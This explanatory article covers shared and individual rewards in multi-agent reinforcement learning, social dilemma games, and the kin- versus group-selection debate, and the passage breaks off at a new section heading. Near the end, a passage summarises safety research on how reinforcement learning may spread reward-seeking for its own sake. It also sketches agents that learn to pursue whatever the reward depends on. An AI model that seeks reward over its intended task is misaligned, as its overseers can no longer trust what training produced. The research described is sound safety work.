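# Shared and individual rewards in multi-agent reinforcement learning and the emergence of cooperation

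## Rewards, social dilemmas and levels of selection

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs, or agents, learn by trial and error in the same environment. Each agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more. The designer of the training decides whether that reward reflects the agent's own results, the whole group's, or a mixture. In evolutionary training, where an algorithm copies and mutates the agents that score best, the designer also decides whether single agents or whole groups compete for a place in the next generation. These decisions matter most in games where an agent can gain at its partners' expense. They also resemble a question long disputed in biology, whether animals help one another because helpful groups outlast selfish ones, and researchers who train agents often borrow vocabulary from that dispute.

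### Learning from reward

Take a single agent first. At each time step the environment is in some state, for instance the positions of everything on a game board. The agent chooses an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, which is just a number. Its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, by which it chooses actions from what it observes. Its return is the total reward it collects over an episode, meaning one run of the game from start to finish. Most algorithms maximise the expected value of a discounted version of the return,

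r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, a common setting, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 percent of an immediate one. An agent that learns this way will tend to undervalue harm that arrives late.

With several agents, the model becomes a Markov game, in which the next state depends on all the agents' actions and each agent has its own reward function. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) sorts these games by how the reward functions relate. In a cooperative game, all agents have the same reward function. In a competitive game, the rewards sum to zero, so one agent's gain is another's loss. In a mixed-motive game, the agents' interests partly agree and partly clash. Agents usually see only part of the state. The other agents are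 also learning, so a policy that worked against their old behaviour may fail against the new.

Suppose five agents play and one of them eats an apple worth 1. Under individual reward, only the eater receives anything. Under shared reward, also called team reward, all five receive the same number, which may be the group's total, its average or a score for joint success. Under prosocial reward, an agent keeps its own reward and receives an extra term that depends on the rewards of others. Individual reward is the easiest to learn from because it closely follows the agent's own actions. Shared reward gives the agents a common interest but makes credit assignment harder, meaning it is harder to work out which action by which agent caused a reward. Du and colleagues note that a single team reward cannot distinguish an agent that does something useful from one that gets in the way. The group may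 then end up with a lazy agent, which learns to do little because it is rewarded for its teammates' work.

### From the prisoner's dilemma to games played over time

A social dilemma is a situation in which each agent does better by not cooperating, yet all do worse if none cooperates. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, give it these payoffs, with the row player's first:

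| | Column player cooperates | Column player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Row player defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The row player earns 4 instead of 3 by defecting if the column player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the column player defects. The same is true for the column player, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

Leibo and colleagues use a somewhat wider definition. R is the payoff for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for defecting on a cooperator and S for cooperating with a defector. The game is a social dilemma if R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, and if players have at least one of two motives to defect, greed (T > R) or fear (P > S). The prisoner's dilemma has both, while Stag Hunt has only fear. In Stag Hunt, mutual cooperation gives each player 4 and defecting on a cooperator gives 3, so nobody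 gains by exploiting a partner. But cooperating alone gives 0, so a player who distrusts their partner may defect.

Tables like these reduce cooperation to a single choice, but people who share a fishery act over months, cooperate to varying degrees, and have time to watch what others do. Leibo and colleagues therefore define a sequential social dilemma as a Markov game with two separate sets of policies, one that counts as cooperating and one as defecting. The researcher plays policies from the two sets against each other, enters the average long-run payoffs in a two-by-two table, and checks whether they satisfy the inequalities. Since cooperation is a matter of degree, the researcher also has to choose thresholds, such as how often an agent may attack its rival before its policy counts as defection.

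*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) extended the definition to N players. Let C(k) be the average payoff of a cooperator, and D(k) that of a defector, when k of the other N − 1 players cooperate. Universal cooperation must be better than universal defection, C(N − 1) > D(0), and better than being the only cooperator, C(N − 1) > C(0). Defectors must also do better than cooperators, D(k) > C(k), when few others cooperate (fear), when many do (greed), or in both cases.

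### Cleanup and Harvest

Much of the experimental work uses two games that Hughes and colleagues describe in detail. In both, five agents move around a small grid for 1,000 time steps. Each agent sees only the squares around it and earns a reward of 1 for every apple it eats.

In Cleanup, apples grow in a field only while a river elsewhere on the map stays reasonably clean. Waste appears in the river with probability 0.5 on each time step until it covers 40 percent of the water. Apples grow more slowly as waste builds up, and they stop growing near that limit. Every episode begins with the river already too dirty for apples to grow, so no agent can eat until one leaves the field to clean. Cleaning earns no reward, and the apples it produces appear in the field, within easy reach of the agents who stayed there.

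In Harvest, the probability that an apple grows back depends on how many other apples remain within two squares. It is 0.05 with three or more, 0.02 with two, 0.005 with one and zero with none. Once the agents strip a patch bare, it stays bare for the rest of the episode. Each agent does best in the short run by eating as fast as it can, but the group does best if everyone holds back, especially where apples are sparse.

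Agents in both games can also fine each other with a beam that subtracts 1 from the user's reward and 50 from the target's, so punishment is possible but wasteful.

Cleanup is a public goods problem, in which some agents must contribute to something everyone enjoys, whereas Harvest is a commons problem, in which every agent must limit what it takes. An agent that stands still does no damage in Harvest but is a free-rider in Cleanup. A reward scheme that makes agents passive could therefore look like a success in Harvest and a failure in Cleanup.

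Hughes and colleagues checked that Harvest and Cleanup are social dilemmas by constraining what some agents could do. In Harvest, they blocked some agents from picking apples in sparse areas. In Cleanup, they removed some agents' ability to clean and gave the rest a small group reward to encourage cleaning. They then trained the agents and plotted what one more cooperator or defector would earn. The curves met the definition of a social dilemma for the policies this procedure produced, but not necessarily for every policy an agent might learn.

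No single score measures how well a group does, so the same researchers report several. Collective return is the sum of all agents' rewards. Equality is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, and equals 1 when all agents earn the same. Sustainability is the average time step at which rewards arrive, which is low if the agents eat everything at the start. A group can score high on one measure and low on another. In Cleanup, for example, two agents who always clean and three who always eat may produce a large total reward but share it very unequally.

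### Reward, fitness and copying

A designer can make three choices about individuals and groups. The first is whether agents learn during their lifetime from individual or group rewards. The second is the level of selection, which is whether the algorithm uses the fitness scores of individuals or of groups to choose which agents, or parts of agents, to copy into the next generation. The third is whether the agents in a group are copies of one another.

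In *Genetic Team Composition and Level of Selection in the Evolution of Cooperation*, Waibel, Keller and Floreano (2009) independently varied the genetic composition of teams and the level of selection, using teams of ten simulated robots that gathered tokens. The robots did not learn, so reward in the sense above played no part. In a clonal team one genome controlled all ten robots, while in a mixed team each robot had its own. Under individual selection the algorithm picked parents from the whole population by their own scores, and under team selection it picked teams by the sum of their members' scores. This gave four combinations. Waibel and colleagues remark that earlier work rarely discussed the choice of selection level. They also distinguish the level of selection from credit assignment. In one of their tasks, a large token that took two robots to move earned a point for every member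 of the team, but a designer could still select robots individually.

Copying agents within a team has its own effect on cooperation. Selection cannot favor one member of a clonal team over another, because every member passes on the same genome. *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* isolated this effect by evolving populations of 100 simulated robots for 500 generations, with each robot paired with either a clone of itself or a random partner. Helping rose to high rates among the clones in repeated runs, while robots with random partners helped less often than chance would produce. Biologists measure the degree of copying as relatedness, which is how much more alike an agent and its partners are than agents drawn at random from the population. *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* varied relatedness by mixing clones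 in groups of eight. Eight identical robots gave a relatedness of 1, seven clones and one outsider about 0.75, and random groups 0. In reinforcement learning, the counterpart of a clonal team is parameter sharing, in which every agent runs on the same set of network weights.

Reward and fitness are easier to confuse, because both measure how well an agent is doing. But an agent learns from its reward and not from its fitness, which determines whether it leaves copies. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, showed that the best reward need not resemble the fitness it serves. Their agent lived on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by one for each step on which it was not hungry. Drinking did not raise its fitness directly, but it could not eat while thirsty. They tried 3,240 reward functions, and every one that beat the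 best reward built from fitness alone contained a penalty for thirst. The penalty helped the agent learn to drink, which it had to do to keep eating. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) uses no explicit fitness score. Its agents inherit slightly mutated reward functions from their parents, learn from them, and die of age or hunger, so a reward function spreads only if the agents that carry it have more surviving offspring.

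A single system can also combine individual and group selection. *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) used population-based training, which trains many agents at once by reinforcement learning and periodically copies and mutates the fitter ones. Each agent had a policy network that chose actions and a reward network that adjusted the agent's reward based on how the others were doing. In one version, the five agents in an episode had different policy networks but shared a reward network. The algorithm copied policy networks according to individual returns and reward networks according to the return of the whole group.

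### The dispute in biology

Biologists call a behaviour altruistic if it lowers the actor's expected number of offspring and raises another's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* gives the example of vervet monkeys, which draw a predator's attention to themselves when they warn others. Darwin suggested in 1871 that a tribe with many self-sacrificing members would defeat its rivals, and well into the twentieth century many ecologists assumed that selection favours the good of the group. George Williams and John Maynard Smith challenged that assumption in the 1960s. Within a group of altruists, a selfish mutant receives help without giving any and so leaves more offspring. Since individuals reproduce faster than groups do, selfishness should spread before selection between groups can eliminate it. In 1964 William Hamilton proposed another explanation, kin selection,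 in which a gene for helping can spread if the help goes to relatives, who are likely to carry the same gene, and the benefit is large enough to satisfy what is now called Hamilton's rule.

Group selection later came back in a more careful form. Wilson and Wilson (2008), in *Rethinking the Theoretical Foundation of Sociobiology*, concede that its early supporters were naive, but argue that biologists should measure selection within and between groups case by case instead of dismissing between-group selection in advance. According to Kramer and Meunier (2016), in *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution*, most biologists now regard kin selection and group selection as formally equivalent, since the Price equation can divide up the same evolutionary change under either theory, and both require altruists to meet other altruists more often than they would by chance. van Veelen (2020),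 in *The group selection–inclusive fitness equivalence claim*, rejects the equivalence outright. Martins and Nomura (2026), in *Beyond formal equivalence*, reviewed 94 studies, 68 of which discussed the question. Of these, 12 affirmed equivalence without reservation, 3 denied it, and 53 took qualified positions, for instance that the theories agree mathematically but differ in their causal explanations.

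### What each kind of evidence can show

Theorists can derive the exact conditions under which cooperation is advantageous, but only for games simple enough to write out in full and for agents that meet stated assumptions. A neural network that learns to play the grid game Cleanup, seeing only the squares around its agent, meets such assumptions approximately at best.

Learning experiments deal with agents of that kind, and their failures are hard to interpret. Agents that never clean the river may have learned that free-riding earns more reward, or they may never have connected cleaning with apples that appear later and somewhere else. Hughes and colleagues treat these as separate obstacles, and a new reward can affect either one. If cooperation rises after a change of reward, the experimenter still has to find out whether the change altered the incentives or merely made learning easier.

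Evolutionary experiments allow a researcher to change fitness and copying separately over hundreds of generations, which is not possible with monkeys. They can show that a given level of selection is enough to produce helping under known conditions, but they are much weaker evidence about nature. Williams argued that selection between groups is almost always weaker than selection between individuals, and an algorithm that selects whole teams cannot test this claim because it imposes group selection by design.

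In most of these experiments, agents play with the partners they trained with. Hughes and colleagues warn that training on a group reward fits agents to their particular co-players, so a high return may depend on habits that only those co-players share. Testing agents with unfamiliar partners can show whether it does. Du and colleagues recommend including partners who try to exploit the agent, since a policy that helps everyone is easy to exploit.

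Language-model agents, which act by generating text, have already learned from a vast amount of human writing, much of it about cooperation, before anyone trains them in a team. Experimenters therefore cannot tell how much of a model's cooperation came from the team reward unless they also measure how the same model behaved before team training.

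## Theory: when sharing reward or selecting groups favours cooperation

In one public goods game, five players each have 1 unit of money, which they can keep or pay into a common fund. The fund doubles every contribution and splits the result equally among all five, including those who paid nothing. The game can be solved by hand, and the same few numbers from it appear in the theories of reward sharing, kin selection and group selection.

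A contribution of 1 is doubled to 2 and split equally among the five players, so each gets 0.4. The contributor loses a net 0.6, the other four gain 1.6 between them, and the group gains 1. These amounts don't depend on how many others contribute, so an agent that learns only from its own reward always does best by keeping its money. If all five do so, each ends with 1 instead of the 2 it would have had if all had contributed.

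### How much weight on others is enough

Suppose the designer rewards every agent with its own earnings plus w times the earnings of each other player. A contribution then changes the agent's reward by

−0.6 + 1.6w

and contributing pays when w is above 0.6/1.6, or 0.375. A weight of 0 is individual reward. A weight of 1 gives every agent the group's total, which is shared reward, so in this game the designer needs to go only three-eighths of the way. For n players and a fund that multiplies contributions by k, the threshold is (n − k)/(k(n − 1)). It falls as the fund becomes more productive and rises slowly with the size of the group. With fifty players and a fund that doubles contributions it is 0.49, and it never passes 0.5.

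Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, treat the same problem as an exchange of rewards. Each agent keeps a fraction s of its own reward R and divides the rest equally among the others, so agent i learns from

sRᵢ + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × (the sum of the others' rewards)

Full contribution then requires s < k/n, which is 0.4 here. At this threshold, an agent keeps 40 percent of its own reward and receives 15 percent of each other agent's, so it weighs each of the others at 0.15/0.4 = 0.375, as before. Fully shared reward corresponds to s = 0.2. With fifty players, an agent has to give away more than 96 percent of its reward before contributing pays, even though it still weighs each of the others only about half as much as itself. Willis and colleagues call the highest s at which all agents prefer to cooperate the game's self-interest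 level. They also estimated it for grid games such as Cleanup by training agents at a series of s values.

Their public goods example allows for diminishing returns, so a weight can be high enough to produce some cooperation but not full cooperation. Suppose the fund triples the first half-unit that a player contributes and only doubles the second. The first half-unit is worth contributing once w passes 0.17, and the second once w passes 0.375. An agent with a weight of 0.25 will therefore contribute half its money and keep the rest. This partial cooperation is the best policy for the reward the designer chose, though it may look like a failure of learning.

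Delay raises the threshold. If the fund pays out 100 steps after the contribution and the agents discount with γ = 0.99, a contribution of 1 that the fund doubles is worth only 0.73 when the agent makes its choice, so even a fully shared reward does not favour contributing. At this discount factor, the payout has to arrive within 68 steps. Cleaning the river in Cleanup takes time instead of reward, so the calculation differs, but apples that grow long after the cleaning are discounted in the same way.

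A shared reward can also fail when contributions only work in combination. If the fund pays out only when at least three players contribute, a player who sees two others contributing gets 1.2 back for its 1, so it gains by contributing even if it cares only about its own reward. A player who sees three or four others contributing needs the usual weight of 0.375. If fewer than two others contribute, its contribution produces nothing, and no weight makes contributing worthwhile. Under a fully shared reward, it is therefore stable for everyone to contribute, but also for nobody to, since a lone contributor lowers the group's total by 1. Learning agents could settle in either state. Willis and colleagues exclude such games because they define a social dilemma as a game in which the group does better whenever an agent cooperates.

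### Hamilton's rule

Hamilton's rule has the same form as the condition on the reward weight. An inherited tendency to help spreads if

rb > c

where c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to those it helps, and r is their relatedness. In the game c is 0.6 and b is 1.6, so contributing spreads if r is above 0.375. Relatedness stands exactly where the weight w stood.

To see why, suppose that players inherit whether they contribute, rather than calculating what to do. A contributor loses 0.6 by contributing but gains 0.4 from each contributor among its four partners. If contributors tend to meet contributors, they gain more from their partners than non-contributors do. For a yes-or-no trait like this one, r is the chance that a contributor's partner contributes minus the chance that a non-contributor's partner does. Contributors therefore gain 4 × 0.4 × r, or 1.6r, more from their partners,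 and they earn more overall if that exceeds 0.6.

The similarity must be in the tendency to help. Kramer and Meunier point out that altruism is a losing trait when the individuals it benefits are not altruists, even if they are otherwise genetically very similar to the altruist. Two neural networks could match in nearly all their weights and still have an r near zero for contributing, if they differ in the few weights that determine whether they contribute.

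The weight and the relatedness play the same role in the formula but work through different mechanisms. A reward weight is part of what the agent learns from, and it applies to any partner. An agent with a weight of 0.5 contributes even among four players who never do, because it counts half of their combined gain of 1.6, or 0.8, against its own loss of 0.6. It also earns the least in the group. An algorithm that copied agents according to their own earnings would soon remove it, so this kind of cooperation depends on a designer keeping the weight in place. Relatedness describes who meets whom, and no player needs to care about any other. When r is above 0.375, contributors earn more on average than non-contributors, so cooperation depends on contributors continuing to meet one another.

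*A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* lists assumptions behind Hamilton's original rule, including that each gene has only a small effect and that costs and benefits are additive. The paper's simulated robots violated the first assumption but not the second, and altruism still evolved whenever r exceeded c/b.

### Selection between and within groups

George Price, who came to evolutionary theory after careers in chemistry and science journalism, found a different way to do the accounts. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, writes the change in the average value of a trait z from parents to offspring as

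Δ(average z) = Cov(f, z) + E(f Δz)

where f is a parent's relative fitness, meaning its number of offspring divided by the population average, and Δz is the difference between its offspring and itself. The covariance is the part due to selection. It is positive when parents with more of the trait leave more offspring. The second term covers everything else, such as mutation, and it is zero if offspring are exact copies.

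When a population consists of groups, the covariance between trait and fitness is the sum of two parts. The first is the covariance, across groups, between a group's average trait and its average fitness. The second is the covariance between trait and fitness inside each group, averaged over the groups.

Suppose one group of five has four contributors and another has only one. Fitness is the money a player holds at the end, including the 1 it started with if the player kept it. In the first group, the fund pays everyone 1.6, so contributors finish with 1.6 and the single non-contributor with 2.6. In the second, the fund pays everyone 0.4, so the contributor finishes with 0.4 and the others with 1.4. Average fitness is 1.8 in the first group and 1.2 in the second.

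Each group's share of contributors differs by 0.3 from the average of 0.5, and its fitness differs by 0.3 from the average of 1.5. The between-group term is therefore 0.3 × 0.3, or +0.09. Within each group, a contributor's fitness is 1 lower than a non-contributor's. Multiplying this difference by the variance of the trait, 0.8 × 0.2, gives a within-group term of −0.16. The two terms add up to −0.07, and dividing by the average fitness gives a change of −0.047, so the share of contributors falls from 50 percent to 45 percent.

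The division has to use the average of the whole population. *Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social metabolism* (2026) makes this point and applies the split to the spread of institutions. If each group's internal term were scaled by that group's own average instead, the parts would add up to −0.051, which is not the actual change.

The share of contributors falls in both groups, from 80 to 71 percent in one and from 20 to 7 percent in the other. It falls less across the whole population because the group with more contributors leaves more offspring, nine for every six from the other. If one group has five contributors and the other has none, the within-group term is zero because non-contributors have no contributors in their group to exploit. Contributors then have a fitness of 2 and the others 1, so the share of contributors rises from 50 to 67 percent. The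 table also covers groups that form at random from a large population and groups whose members are just similar enough for the terms to cancel.

| How the groups form | Relatedness r | Between groups | Within groups | Sum | Contributors after one generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0 | +0.05 | −0.20 | −0.15 | 40% |
| Four contributors in one, one in the other | 0.2 | +0.09 | −0.16 | −0.07 | 45% |
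| Just similar enough to break even | 0.375 | +0.125 | −0.125 | 0 | 50% |
| All contributors or none | 1 | +0.25 | 0 | +0.25 | 67% |

The between-group term is positive even when groups form at random, because some groups will contain more contributors than others by chance. So a positive term does not mean that cooperation is spreading.

A designer can remove the within-group term by giving every player its group's average as its fitness, or by copying whole groups according to their totals. Non-contributors then have no advantage over their own partners, and only the between-group term remains. When the groups have either four contributors or one, the share of contributors now rises from 50 to 56 percent, whereas under individual selection it fell to 45. In random groups it rises to 53 percent. Selecting groups therefore favours contributing in this game however the groups form, as long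 as they differ, but it works slowly when they differ little. In random groups the between-group term is also inversely proportional to group size, so it would be a tenth as large in a team of fifty as in a team of five.

Ladley, Wilkinson and Young (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Business*, recount that breeding from the individual hens that laid the most eggs produced aggressive birds that died early. When the geneticist William Muir instead bred from the most productive groups of hens, laying improved and the birds had normal life spans. Ladley and colleagues compared the two methods by simulating the full range of two-player, two-choice games. Each player met every other member of its group repeatedly, using a strategy that depended on the partner's recent moves, and a genetic algorithm selected either the best individuals or the best groups. Group selection did better in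 many games, though not all. Where individual and group interests conflicted, it raised both group performance and the average individual's performance, and the resulting groups included members who sacrificed their own score for the rest. Where the two interests agree, theory gives little reason to expect group selection to do better, since selecting on individual scores already favours the same behaviour and those scores are easier to connect with what each player did.

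### One process or two

Across the group with four contributors and the group with one, r is 0.2, because a contributor's partners are contributors 60 percent of the time and a non-contributor's are 40 percent of the time. Hamilton's rule gives −0.6 + 1.6 × 0.2 = −0.28, and multiplying by the trait's variance of 0.25 gives −0.07, the same total as before. Kin selection divides this total into a cost of −0.15 and a benefit through relatives of +0.08, while group selection divides it into +0.09 between groups and −0.16 within them.

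This is the case for calling them two accountings of one process. As Gardner explains it, both start from the covariance between trait and fitness across the whole population. The kin selection approach uses multiple regression to separate the effect of an individual's own trait from the effect of its partners' traits, and relatedness appears as the regression of the partners' genes on its own. The group selection approach separates variation between groups from variation within them. *Mate limitation and sex ratio evolution* gives the conversion in one line:

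bR − c = (b − c)R − c(1 − R)

The first term on the right is selection between groups, and the second is selection within them. In the public goods game, b here is the full 2 that a contribution produces, and c is the full 1 that it costs. R is a relatedness that counts the player as one of its own partners, and it is 0.36 in the example. The answer is again −0.28.

Hamilton accepted this. *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012) credits him with using Price's method for his first clear derivations of kin selection. Discover's *Innate social aptitudes of man*, a discussion of his 1975 paper of that name, reports that he privately admitted Price's version was simpler and more general than his own. In the 1975 paper, he used Price's method to separate levels of selection. ProSocial World (2022), an organisation that promotes group selection, argues that he missed group selection in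 1964 because his original formula tracked only what spreads in the total population, and nobody can see a need for group selection without first noticing that altruists lose inside their own group.

Smith (2020), in *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, cites West and colleagues among others for the view that kin selection and group selection differ in perspective, not in the underlying process. The argument over Traulsen and Nowak's model in *Evolution of cooperation by multilevel selection* (2006) is a good test of that view. In the model, groups grow as their members reproduce, sometimes split on reaching a maximum size, and displace other groups when they split. Cooperation has the advantage if b/c > 1 + n/m, where n is the maximum group size and m the number of groups. Traulsen and Nowak presented this as group selection in its own right, but Lehmann and colleagues replied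 in *Group selection and kin selection* (2007) by deriving the same results from kin selection.

Some, including the philosopher Samir Okasha, accept that the formulas can match but deny that this settles which causes are at work. Martins and Nomura explain that groups can differ in fitness simply because their members do. Suppose a trait gives its owner an extra 0.5 and has no effect on anyone else. In the two groups of the example, it would still produce a between-group term of +0.045. Contextual analysis avoids this problem by separating the effect of a player's own trait on its fitness from the effect of its group's average. For the public goods game, these effects are −1 for contributing and +2 for being in a group of contributors. For the private trait, they are +0.5 and 0, so the analysis correctly shows no group selection.

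Martins and Nomura also distinguish two meanings of multilevel selection. In the first, groups affect how well their members reproduce, and the researcher counts individuals. In the second, groups themselves reproduce or die out, and the researcher counts groups. The public goods calculation above is of the first kind. An algorithm that copies whole teams is of the second, though a researcher can still count the individuals in each team.

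van Veelen has a more basic objection. He agrees that Hamilton's rule gets the direction of selection right when the effect of cooperating does not depend on how many others cooperate. When it does depend on that, he argues, no meaningful costs and benefits will always make the rule work, and its defenders have to reverse-engineer values that fit. The version of the game in which the fund needs three contributors shows what he means. In the group with four contributors, a contribution costs the giver 0.6 and gives the others 1.6. In the group with one, it costs 1 and gives the others nothing. A regression over both groups finds a cost of 0.47 and a benefit of 2.13. With those numbers the rule correctly predicts a slight fall, from 50 to 49 percent, but they do not describe a contribution in either group.

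Gardner replies that Price's equation does not require a linear relationship between a trait and fitness. Selection on a trait depends only on the average slope of fitness against that trait, so the regression gives the right answer for the generation it describes even when the true relationship is nonlinear. Van Veelen and colleagues had joked that the equation is like a footballer explaining that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner answers that this is useful information for a child who does not yet know the aim of the game. He values the equation as a definition of selection rather than mainly as a way to predict evolution.

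Both seem to be right about what they are discussing. The fitted values describe what happened, but a designer wants to know what will happen under a different grouping or reward, and the values can only help with that if they stay the same when the conditions change. They do in the original game, but in the three-contributor version the cost of 0.47 would change if the groups did. *Towards a mechanistic foundation of evolutionary theory* makes a related criticism, that Price's equation describes one generation of individuals and does not model groups at all. For example, the rise to 67 percent in uniform groups continues only if the next generation also sorts itself into uniform groups, and the equation cannot be used to determine whether it will.

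### Copies and credit

Under individual reward, the usual training methods do not lead agents that share parameters to cooperate as clones do, even though these agents are as alike as clones.

Selection favours contributing when each team consists of clones. If all five players carry a genome that contributes, each ends with 2. If they carry one that keeps its money, each ends with 1. An algorithm that compares the two genomes on the score of any single player will prefer the contributor, because that player's score already includes what its four copies gave it. The difference of +1 is the total effect of one player's contribution on the team, since the contributor loses 0.6 and its four copies gain 1.6 between them.

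Now consider a policy gradient, the family of reinforcement learning methods behind most of the experiments with neural networks. After an episode, the learner adjusts the weights in proportion to

Σᵢ Rᵢ ∇ log π(aᵢ | oᵢ)

where Rᵢ is agent i's return and π(aᵢ | oᵢ) is the probability that the policy gave to the action agent i took, given what it observed. The gradient symbol ∇ marks the direction in which to change the weights to make that action more likely. In words, the learner makes each agent's action more likely to the extent that this agent did well.

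If three agents contribute and two do not, each contributor gains 0.2 and each non-contributor gains 1.2. The learner therefore pushes six times as hard towards each choice to keep the money as towards each choice to contribute. On average, contributing lowers an agent's own return by 0.6. The agent benefits from its partners' contributions whether or not it contributes, so their effect averages out. All five agents train the same weights, but they all push those weights towards keeping the money. The formula never multiplies one agent's action by another agent's return, so the 1.6 that a contribution gives to the others does not count in its favour.

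If each agent's return in the formula is the group's total, the credit for a contribution includes the missing 1.6 and equals +1, as it does under selection among clones. But sharing reward makes credit assignment harder. Every agent in the episode just described receives the same total of 3, so the learner has to compare that episode with others, such as one in which four agents contribute and the total is 4. The signal becomes noisier as more agents vary their behaviour at once.

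| Procedure | Average credit for one contribution |
|---|---|
| Policy gradient, individual reward, separate weights | −0.6 |
| Policy gradient, individual reward, shared weights | −0.6 |
| Policy gradient, own reward plus w times each other player's | −0.6 + 1.6w |
| Policy gradient, group average as reward | +0.2 |
| Policy gradient, group total as reward | +1 |
| Selection on own score, random partners | −0.6 |
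| Selection on own score, clones as partners | +1 |

A team with shared weights and individual reward therefore belongs with random strangers in Hamilton's scheme, even though its members are copies. This is because a policy gradient method explores by randomising each agent's action separately, so when one agent happens to contribute, its copies are no more likely than usual to contribute in that round. A mutation, by contrast, changes the behaviour of all five clones together, so comparing the old genome with the new one includes the clones' effects on one another.

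Some ways of training agents with shared weights would therefore give the full credit even under individual reward. Evolution strategies, which alter the weights at random and keep the alterations that score well, behave like selection among clones if all the agents in an episode run on the same altered weights. Population-based training does too when it compares whole networks in this way, but only in its copying step and not in the learning between copies. Even a policy gradient would give the full credit if all five agents drew the same random numbers and so always made the same choice at the same moment, but they would then be acting as a single agent.

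The result in the table is for a single round. In repeated games, if agents remember what their partners did and return favours, a contribution can raise the giver's own later rewards, and a policy gradient on individual reward will take that into account. Individual reward can therefore support cooperation through reciprocity, but it still gives no credit for benefits that never return to the agent.

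### How traits spread in training

Natural selection and gradient learning share some mathematics. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) derives both from Price's equation by dividing any change in a learner's parameters into a force towards better performance, a metric that rescales the step, and a bias. It also describes the equation as a notation for change. The equation therefore does not determine whose reward should count as performance. Two training runs can fit the same formula and lead to opposite behaviour in the public goods game, depending on whether the designer measures performance by each agent's own return or the group's.

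The simple covariance also differs from what happens in large networks, where one set of weights produces many behaviours. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) studies this in language models at the start of reinforcement learning. It derives a relation that predicts how fast a measurable trait, such as answer length, will change, and notes that the relation resembles an equation by the geneticist Russell Lande. In Lande's equation, a trait can change because it shares genes with another trait that selection favours. For a mathematics task and a set of logic puzzles, the relation predicted longer answers even though longer answers to the same problem tended to earn less reward. When the prompt asked for a direct answer in at most 32 tokens (word fragments), the relation predicted shorter answers, and they shrank to 8 tokens by the fifth training step.

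The same could happen to cooperation. In the public goods game, contributing is the only trait, and whether training raises or lowers it depends on the sign of its credit. In a language model, willingness to help a teammate may share weights with clear writing or obedience to instructions, and training could raise or lower it along with them. The thresholds above show which behaviour a reward favours, but they are a weaker guide to what a large network will do in its first steps of training.

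Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, examines why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, describes the separate training pressures on a trait as quantities that researchers can measure and compare, and the team tested it on several training set-ups. The aim is to find the pressures that make misaligned traits spread, so that developers can act on the cause. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward for its own sake. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, had led to a similar hypothesis. In that model, reward-seeking reasoning can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the training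 is diverse enough.

A team trained on shared reward in one game may learn a habit of contributing, while a team trained on shared reward in many different games may learn to find out what the reward depends on and pursue that. Both teams would contribute as long as the reward was shared. If the designer later rewarded each agent for its own earnings, the second team would have a reason to stop at once, but the first might continue until further training gradually removed the habit.

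## Experiments with individual rewards

In a single round of the public goods game, an agent that learns only from its own earnings keeps its money. Most experiments use longer games, in which agents can hunt together, shoot at each other or choose whom to play with. Self-interested learners do not always exploit one another in these games, and when they do, it is not always because of the payoffs.

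### Gathering and Wolfpack

This line of work goes back to 2017, when Leibo and colleagues trained pairs of agents in two small grid games. They used deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates how much future reward each action will bring, and the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. Each agent had its own network, learned from its own reward and treated the other agent as part of the environment.

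In the game Gathering, collecting an apple earns a reward of 1, and the apple grows back after a fixed delay. Players can fire a beam, and a player hit twice leaves the game for a set time. Hitting a player earns no reward, but removing a rival leaves the shooter alone with the apples. Leibo and colleagues varied the regrowth delay and the removal time, trained agents for 40 million steps and counted how often they fired while both were in the game. Agents fired more often when apples were scarce or removal lasted longer. When the researchers played aggressive policies against peaceful ones, most of the dilemmas they found were prisoner's dilemmas. Against an aggressive player, fighting back earns more than staying peaceful, because two players who keep removing each other each get some time alone with the apples.

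In the game Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one touches it, every wolf within a certain radius gets a reward, plus a bonus if both are there. The wolves hunted together more often when the bonus or the radius was larger. They either met first and then hunted, or one wolf found the prey and waited for the other. Each wolf was trained only on its own reward, but with a large enough bonus, it earned more by hunting with its partner than by hunting alone.

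Larger neural networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues explain this by how hard each behaviour is to learn. A peaceful gatherer can almost ignore its rival, while an aggressive one has to track and aim at it. In Wolfpack, a lone hunter only has to follow the prey, while a pack hunter must also keep track of its partner. A larger network can learn the harder behaviour, which is aggression in Gathering and cooperation in Wolfpack. The researchers proposed this explanation after seeing the result and did not measure difficulty separately. But both games can have the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, so no one could have predicted the difference from the payoff table alone.

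More patient agents, which discounted the future less, defected more in both games. In Gathering, this is probably because firing the beam takes time now and brings extra apples only later.

### The shared orchard

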